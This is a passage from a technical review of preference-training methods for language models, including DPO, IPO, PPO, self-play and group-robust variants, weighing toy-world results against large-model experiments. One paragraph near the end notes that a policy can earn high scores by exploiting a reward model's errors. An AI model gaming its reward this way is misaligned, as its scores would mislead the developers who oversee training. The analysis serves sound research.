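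Here η is a step size. Nobody can compute the normalising sum for a language model, so the method approximates its logarithm by η/2. It samples responses, estimates their win rates with a preference model, and trains the new policy so that the log ratio of each response's new probability to its old one is close to η × (win rate − 1/2).

In a toy world one can run the exact update, and the policy doesn't converge. Starting near the equilibrium of the 75% cycle with η = 1, the policy circles the equilibrium about once every 44 rounds, and its distance from it grows by roughly 1% each round. The mathematical guarantee for this kind of update applies to the average of the policies over all rounds, not to the last policy, so an experiment should score both.

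Other methods are designed to make the last policy converge. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares three of them on a cycle of three responses, where each response always beats the next. The reference policy is (11/18, 1/3, 1/18), and both players have a KL penalty with β = 0.01. Because the penalty is weak, the equilibrium is nearly uniform, at about (0.345, 0.317, 0.337). An online version of IPO was the least stable. EGPO was steadier early on, and the paper's own method, Nash Prox, did better later.

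Wu and colleagues report that self-play beat repeated DPO and IPO on several language-model benchmarks. Their 7-billion-parameter model gained over 11 points to reach a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4-Turbo. These results support the training method, but they don't show that cyclic preferences explain the improvement, because the experiments didn't separate prompts with such preferences from the rest.

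### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Developers often repeat preference training, using responses from the latest model and sometimes making that model the new reference. Chen and colleagues describe this with two numbers between 0 and 1. α is how closely the reference follows the current policy, and λ is the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy. For a symmetric cycle with win rates of ½ + a and a uniform starting reference, they prove that repeated IPO keeps circling the uniform policy if

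$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1$$

Their β is the inverse of τ. In the 75% cycle, a is 0.25. With a fixed reference and fully fresh responses, the policy circles when τ is below 0.144. If the current policy replaces the reference every round (α = 1), it circles at every τ. The exact self-play update above is this case, with τ = 1/η.

Another of their theorems guarantees that training converges from any starting point when τ is above 0.217, again with a fixed reference and fresh responses. Drawing half the responses from a fixed source halves both thresholds.

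The corresponding threshold for DPO is β = 0.577, exactly four times IPO's. Near a 50% win rate, the fitted utility gap is about four times the win-rate gap, so the same β gives DPO a larger step. The higher threshold therefore doesn't mean DPO is less stable in any useful sense.

Worlds without cycles have the opposite problem. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, exact labels and α = 1, each round of DPO multiplies each response's probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, so after n rounds the policy is the known optimum for β/n. Five rounds at β = 1 raise A's probability to 0.993. Chen and colleagues call this collapse and prove a similar result for IPO in nearly all strongly transitive worlds. If α is 0.9, the policy instead settles at the optimum for β = 0.1.

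If everyone agrees that A is best, collapse only reduces variety, and a developer could have got the same policy by choosing a smaller β. Collapse is more worrying when annotators disagree. In the world with utilities (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 4), repeated IPO with α = 1 ends up always answering A, which is the worst response for 40% of people.

Chen and colleagues also ran 3,000 rounds of retraining on win rates built from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated model responses. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they picked one rated attribute at random and turned the difference in scores into a win probability. This gave 118 cyclic worlds and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, each with four responses. Both problems grew with α and λ/τ, as the theory predicts. But a cycle here can arise because different pairs were judged on different attributes, so the experiment doesn't show how often people's overall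 preferences form cycles. It also retrained the model many more times than most developers would.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Another possible aim is to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest DPO or IPO loss of any group. Training alternates between updating the policy and raising the weight of groups with high losses. The policy sees which group it is answering, as part of the prompt. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.)

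The synthetic world has prompts in the unit square, eight responses and two groups. A log-linear policy with four weights learns from 300 comparisons. The groups differ in size in one version of the world, in which responses appear in their data in another, and in both in a third. Over 20 seeds, the robust methods had lower worst-group loss and worst-group reward error than ordinary DPO and IPO. They also beat a baseline that only corrects for group size, though by a smaller margin when the groups differed only in size.

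However, the groups in this world don't disagree. With the features and weights printed in the main text, both groups' utilities work out to

$$s\,(\cos \pi x_1 + \cos \pi x_2) + \frac{3}{s}\,(\sin \pi x_1 + \sin \pi x_2), \qquad s = 1 + \frac{y}{8}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the prompt's coordinates and $y$ is the number of the response. The two groups have the same features in a different order, so each needs a different set of weights to express the same preferences, and the policy has only one set. The experiment tests how to share a limited policy between groups, which is a real problem, but not how to settle a conflict of values. A tabular policy that sees the group would have no trade-off to make.

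Ramesh and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from five countries, where opinions differ. The robust version of IPO improved results for the worst-served country. They acknowledge that the method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it can lower average performance.

Hiding the group from the policy can create a genuine conflict. If the two groups' utilities for responses A, B and C are (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 4) and the reference is uniform, minimising the worst group's DPO loss returns the reference policy, because any move towards A or C raises one group's loss.

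### Average utility or votes

These targets can disagree even in a world with three responses. In this example, the group that ranks the responses A, B, C (60%) has utilities of (2, 1, 0) for A, B and C, and the group that ranks them B, C, A (40%) has utilities of (0, 2, 1). In the last column, only the majority's utility for A changes, from 2 to 20.

| Policy | Average utility | Worst group's utility | Best opponent's win rate | Average utility if the majority values A at 20 |
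|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 12.0 |
| Always B | 1.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Uniform | 1.0 | 1 | 0.63 | 4.6 |

People who judge a method by average utility would choose B in the original world and A in the altered one. They can argue that a mild preference shouldn't outweigh a strong one, and that a majority can otherwise impose large losses on everyone else. They can compute the average in a toy world, but no method trained on the labels could choose correctly by this standard in both worlds, because these annotators always pick their favourite and so give the same labels in each. Average utility also assumes that one person's 20 and another's 2 are on the same scale, which is true in a toy world only because the designer defines them that way.

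Voting rules avoid both problems, since they need only the win rates and give each annotator an equal say, but people who prefer them still have to pick one. Majority rule and the Nash equilibrium choose A, while Borda chooses B, the compromise that nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues mention the standard objection that Borda can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

The equilibrium can also be defended on average utility. Halpern and colleagues consider Bradley-Terry annotators whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and are multiplied by η before the noise is added, so η here measures how reliable the labels are. They divide the highest possible average utility by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst world consistent with the labels. For large η, this ratio is at most about η/2 for the equilibrium, and no rule can guarantee a lower ratio from one comparison per annotator.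 For a Bradley-Terry fit without a KL penalty, the ratio is at least about η. These results compare worst cases, though, and in the first column of the table Borda's choice has higher average utility than the equilibrium.

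## What toy results show about large language models

A toy experiment can support three claims about language models, which need different amounts of evidence: that a failure can happen, that it will happen in a particular model, and that it will be a certain size.

The one-parameter policy of Gopalan and colleagues ended up worse than its reference after DPO with unlimited data. This counterexample disproves the claim that DPO always improves a policy given enough data. The toy doesn't have to resemble a language model, because the claim covers toys as well.

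The one-parameter policy failed because it was too inflexible and its data too lopsided. A language model would fail in this way only under similar conditions, and finding out whether they hold requires evidence about that model, which the toy experiment can't provide. The experiment does suggest what to measure, such as how often each kind of response appears in the comparisons.

Toy results give the third claim almost no support, because the designer's choices determine the size of the effect. Changing only how often each pair appeared turned that policy's decline into an improvement.

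Some mathematical results illustrated by a toy also apply beyond it. For example, DPO has no finite optimum when labels are unanimous, and this holds for any model that can keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses. But this result describes the limit of training, and a language model may stop training long before then.

### What the toys leave out

Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{94}$ different responses. A dataset of 60,000 pairs contains at most 120,000 of them, so nearly all possible responses are unseen, whereas two of the ten responses in the toy world of *3D-Properties* are unseen.

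In the same paper's language-model tests, Baichuan2-33B gives its own answers to mathematics problems an average log probability of −0.36 per token. At that rate, a 200-token answer has a log probability of −72, or one chance in about $2 \times 10^{31}$. Suppose a tabular policy had a separate logit for every such answer, and DPO at β = 0.1 trained it on one pair until the implied probability of the chosen answer winning was 99.3%. The log-ratio gap between the two answers would be 50. Half of that would come from the chosen answer, whose log probability would rise from −72 to −47, so the policy would still practically never produce it.

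Preference training can change a language model's output only because making one answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely. A tabular world lacks this effect. Its results are still correct, but they describe policies that can give individual responses a substantial probability.

Real responses share tokens, so many unseen responses resemble those in the data. Suppose the chosen answer to a question and an equally good paraphrase each have a probability of 0.10, and all other answers are bad. If training lowers the chosen answer to 0.05 but raises the paraphrase to 0.60, the chance of a good answer rises from 0.20 to 0.65. Most toy experiments would count this as a failure because the chosen answer became less likely. Training can also move probability to a similar but wrong answer, such as a proof with one wrong sign, which shares nearly all its tokens with the correct proof.

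Pretraining affects which responses become more likely together. A pretrained model already represents similar answers in similar ways, unlike a small network with random starting weights, so training affects unseen answers more systematically. This helps if the labels teach the model to prefer correct answers. But if the chosen answers also happen to be longer, it could do more harm than in a toy, because the model might lengthen its answers to every prompt.

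*3D-Properties* also trains its toy model for 500 epochs instead of the usual one. The paper justifies this by comparing each toy response to a token, since real training encounters the same token many times. This comparison fits poorly with the paper's own finding that the claimed imbalance arises only for whole responses. The paper describes its toy as a simulation that amplifies effects that are weaker and harder to see in real training, and its limitations section says that real language models may involve factors the study didn't explore.

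A model can come close to the toy's situation even after one pass over its training data. When a model was trained with DPO on mathematics problems for a second epoch, it distinguished chosen from rejected responses in the training data with 100% accuracy, and the loss became very small.

Finally, toys leave out human annotators, who disagree with each other and sometimes judge pairs with no good answer. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%, which they attribute to less noise and controversy in the data. Most of the other experiments below also leave out human annotators, because their labels come from GPT-4, a reward model or software tests.

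### On-policy pairs in two Baichuan models

In the toy world of *3D-Properties*, training caused the fewest problems when both the chosen and rejected responses were on-policy. The researchers then tested all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses on Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters. For on-policy pairs, the 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem from the MATH dataset, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and the off-policy rejected responses came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

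GPT-4 also graded the results. The table gives the percentage of answers with the top score on 2,000 MATH problems and on 1,072 problems from SuperCLUE-Math, which the researchers used only for testing.

| Chosen / rejected | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| On-policy / on-policy | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
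| Off-policy / on-policy | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| On-policy / off-policy | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Off-policy / off-policy | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

The paper reports that, on the two tests combined, the 13B model scored 32.2% before training, 37.1% after training with on-policy pairs and 26.8% with off-policy pairs. The 33B model scored 44.5%, 47.5% and 46.6%. On-policy pairs did best in both models, as in the toy, but fully off-policy pairs harmed only the smaller model. The 33B model's two trained versions differ by 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of that difference, about 1.3 points if the two sets of scores are independent.

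(The combined figures for the 13B model seem to have the weights of the two tests swapped. Weighting by the number of problems gives 20.1%, 23.6% and 15.9%, in the same order.)

The larger model got worse on SuperCLUE when only one response in each pair was its own. It may have lowered its loss by learning to recognise its own answers instead of correct ones. The paper's log probabilities fit this explanation. Training widened the 33B model's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses by 0.23 and 0.32 per token with the two kinds of mixed pairs, by 0.13 with fully off-policy pairs, and by 0.001 with on-policy pairs. For 200-token answers at β = 0.1, a widening of 0.001 raises the implied chance that the chosen response wins from 50% to 50.5%, while 0.23 raises it to 99%. The toy couldn't have shown this effect because its responses are indices, which have no style to recognise.

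The paper explains the results by how fast the rejected responses lose probability. Their probability did fall most slowly with on-policy pairs, but scores in the other three cases don't track the rate of decline. In the 13B model, it fell fastest when the chosen responses were off-policy and the rejected ones on-policy, and this case had the second-best scores. The toy's most striking result was that the chosen responses also lost probability. In the language models, this happened only with on-policy pairs, which had the best overall score in both models.

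Another complication is that some of the 13B model's improvement may come from imitating a stronger model. Its "on-policy" pairs came from the 33B model, because the 13B model couldn't produce enough good answers. The paper argues that the two models' outputs have nearly the same distribution, since both were trained on the same data. But the 13B model gives these answers a log probability of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 for the 33B model.

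Flex-DPO looked promising in the toy setting but made little difference in large language model tests. With the 33B model and on-policy pairs, it scored 30.1% on MATH and 81.2% on SuperCLUE, compared with 29.9% and 80.2% for ordinary DPO. Both differences are smaller than the standard error of a single score.

### DPO against PPO

After their 8-by-8 world, Xu and colleagues ran experiments on four language-model datasets, using Llama-2-7B for the two chat datasets and Code Llama 34B for the two programming datasets. Iterative DPO, in the fourth column, trains on fresh responses from the model, labeled by a reward model or by software tests.

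| Measure | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO did better than DPO in all of the paper's comparisons, which agrees with the toy result. The CodeContest result looks most like the toy's failure, because the model produced a lot of meaningless code after one epoch of DPO. The training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, so they may have been far from what the model would have written.

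These comparisons don't confirm the toy's explanation, however. In the programming tasks, PPO received its reward directly from software tests, whereas in the toy it used a learned reward model. PPO's results also depended on tuning, enough to reverse its ranking against iterative DPO. A basic version with a batch size of 64 solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than the untrained model or iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages (PPO's estimates of how much better a response is than expected) raised this to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%.

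The final improvement, to 44.4%, came from letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one, which loosens the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues credit that penalty for PPO's success in the toy setting, but suggest here that keeping the model too close to its starting point can hurt performance on hard tasks.

They also tested whether a mismatch between the model and the data explains DPO's weakness. DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4% with a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned only on general instructions. First fine-tuning the model on safe responses from SafeRLHF raised this to 71.8%. This fits their explanation, but the extra fine-tuning also directly taught the model to give safe answers.

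*3D-Properties* found a smaller advantage for PPO on writing Chinese poems and advertising slogans. The 33B model did better with PPO than with DPO on six of seven measures, such as rhyme and word count. DPO also outperformed the original model on all seven.

PPO doesn't always perform best, even with fresh responses from the policy. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on four text-generation tasks in which a formula or short program computes the true reward.

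- *Unique Nouns* rewards the number of different nouns in a 50-token response.
- *Word Collector* rewards the use of as many words as possible from a list of 30.
- *Contrastive Distillation* rewards text that a larger model finds more probable than a smaller one does.
- *Math Expressions* penalises deviations from the correct step-by-step solution.

Each method had 50,000 labelled pairs. In the table, "DPO on fresh pairs" means that the current policy generates new pairs throughout training and a fixed reward model labels them.

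| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO, fixed reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on fresh pairs, fixed reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Ordinary DPO beat PPO on two of the four tasks, though only slightly on Word Collector. The method in the last row keeps the DPO loss and scores highest on all four tasks, so much of ordinary DPO's disadvantage on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions came from its fixed data. PPO may also be capable of higher scores, because Singhal and colleagues used a batch size of 64, which worked badly for Xu and colleagues.

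Ivison and colleagues object that earlier comparisons of DPO and PPO usually covered narrow domains, relied on true rewards or used small synthetic settings. In their own comparison, PPO had the higher average score on each of five preference datasets, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. On average, it was ahead by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. So PPO usually outperforms DPO, as in the toy result, but its advantage ranges from a fraction of a point to 22 points on CodeContest.

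All of these comparisons date from 2024 and use models that are now far behind the best available. They are useful for checking what the toys predicted at the time, but they can't show which method works better today.

### When the chosen response loses probability

Cho and colleagues looked for the same decline in a real model. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. Under DPO, the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, and the rejected ones fell faster. The decline therefore also occurs in a language model, although 100 passes over the same pairs is closer to a toy experiment than to ordinary training.

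DPOP did poorly in the toy setting, but in the language model it raised the probability of chosen responses, lowered that of rejected ones and kept the model close to its reference. DPO+NLL looked good in the toy setting but moved the language model far from its reference. Of the alternatives, only BDPO, which the researchers proposed themselves, did well in both settings.

According to an appendix, the toy model moves further from its reference than real models do, and real models tend to stay close even under aggressive training. But the main text reports large departures from the reference for both DPO and DPO+NLL.

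Cho and colleagues also found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell under DPO. They infer that similar responses likely lost probability too, and that irrelevant ones gained it. The measurement can't establish this, because the combined probability would also fall if the model shifted probability to good paraphrases of the chosen responses.

A model doesn't necessarily get worse when the probability of the chosen response falls. In separate runs, the same small model scored 23.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, after supervised fine-tuning alone and 25.3 after DPO. The on-policy runs in *3D-Properties* are stronger evidence because the chosen responses lost probability and the overall scores rose in the same runs.

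BDPO scored highest on IFEval, with 27.2 for the small model and 74.3 for a model with 7 billion parameters. DPO scored 72.7 on the larger model. However, the researchers ran each configuration only once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the small model's scores have a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, even before counting variation between training runs. The ranking of the remedies is therefore uncertain.

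### Later tests of on-policy data

The off-policy responses in the Baichuan experiment differed from the on-policy ones in both origin and quality. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors better in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort the responses to each prompt into five quality levels.

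On UltraFeedback prompts, pairing the worst response with increasingly good chosen ones raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the chosen one and only the rejected one varied, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. In this test, the quality of the chosen responses mattered much more than that of the rejected ones, which the toy papers had focused on.

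Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain. Scores on other benchmarks changed less, and with good chosen responses the truthfulness score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. On-policy data therefore still seems to help, but how much depends on the rest of the dataset and on the benchmark.

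Pan and colleagues also analysed training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. They prove that, for small β, DPO in this setting approximately imitates the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In their experiment on UltraFeedback, this training reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation.

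Another of their theorems states that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that is absent from the data. The earlier examples with an unseen C showed that, in a tabular policy, DPO leaves such a response's logit unchanged but can change its probability.

The best mixture may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that a model needs different preference pairs at different stages of alignment. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies the simplest on-policy method, where the current policy generates every new batch, and notes that a fixed dataset can reinforce the starting model's bad behaviour. Neither question arises in a toy that sets the starting probabilities once and uses the same pairs throughout.

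### Steps between a toy and a full-size model

A toy world with three responses differs from a full-size chat model in many ways, so if a result holds in the toy world but not in the chat model, it is hard to tell why. Intermediate experiments can add the missing features a few at a time.

One step up from a toy world is to replace the table of responses with a small language model and keep a programmed reward. Singhal and colleagues used pretrained models with 125 million parameters for three of their tasks and one with 1.3 billion for Math Expressions. This adds tokens, pretraining and a huge number of possible responses, but researchers can still compute the true utility of any response.

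A language model has too many possible responses to list, but researchers can sometimes estimate the best possible score, $\beta \log Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ is an average of $e^{u/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, they can estimate it from 10,000 samples if the model is small and the reward program is fast.

This works only if the samples include responses that are common under the known optimum. Suppose the number of listed words in a Word Collector response follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3 under the reference policy. At β = 1, the optimum has a mean of about 8 words, and about 120 of the 10,000 samples would have at least that many. At β = 0.5, the optimum has a mean of 22, and fewer than one sample in a billion would have even 20. The estimate would then be far too low, and a badly trained policy could appear to have almost no regret.

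With a programmed reward, researchers can also check the reward model as the policy changes. Singhal and colleagues repeatedly sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and compared the reward model's ranking of each pair with the true ranking. On most tasks, a fixed reward model became less accurate as the policy trained, and at some points its accuracy was close to that of random guessing.

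D2PO collects a few new true labels during training, updates the reward model with them, and then uses the reward model to label many more pairs. On Word Collector, it needed 100 new labels to reach a score that took 300 when the policy learned only from the true labels. The advantage was less clear on Math Expressions.

In the next step, a large reward model replaces the program and stands in for human judgement, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with a 6-billion-parameter model. The utility can then depend on the meaning of a response in ways that no short program captures, and researchers can still score as many responses as they like. But the reward model makes errors, and a policy can score well by exploiting them. Singhal and colleagues ran D2PO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model with either GPT-4 or a reward model as the judge. D2PO earned higher rewards than the alternatives,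 but the results on AlpacaEval 2 showed no consistent pattern.

The same intermediate steps could test the failure of the one-parameter policy. One could prepare three kinds of Word Collector responses, with many, some and none of the listed words, and draw the labels from Bradley-Terry. The first run would compare each pair of kinds equally often, and the second would mostly compare "some" with "none". If only the second run lowers the true reward, the failure also occurs in a model with tokens and pretraining. If neither does, one could freeze most of the network and repeat both runs to see whether the failure appears when the policy has fewer free parameters.
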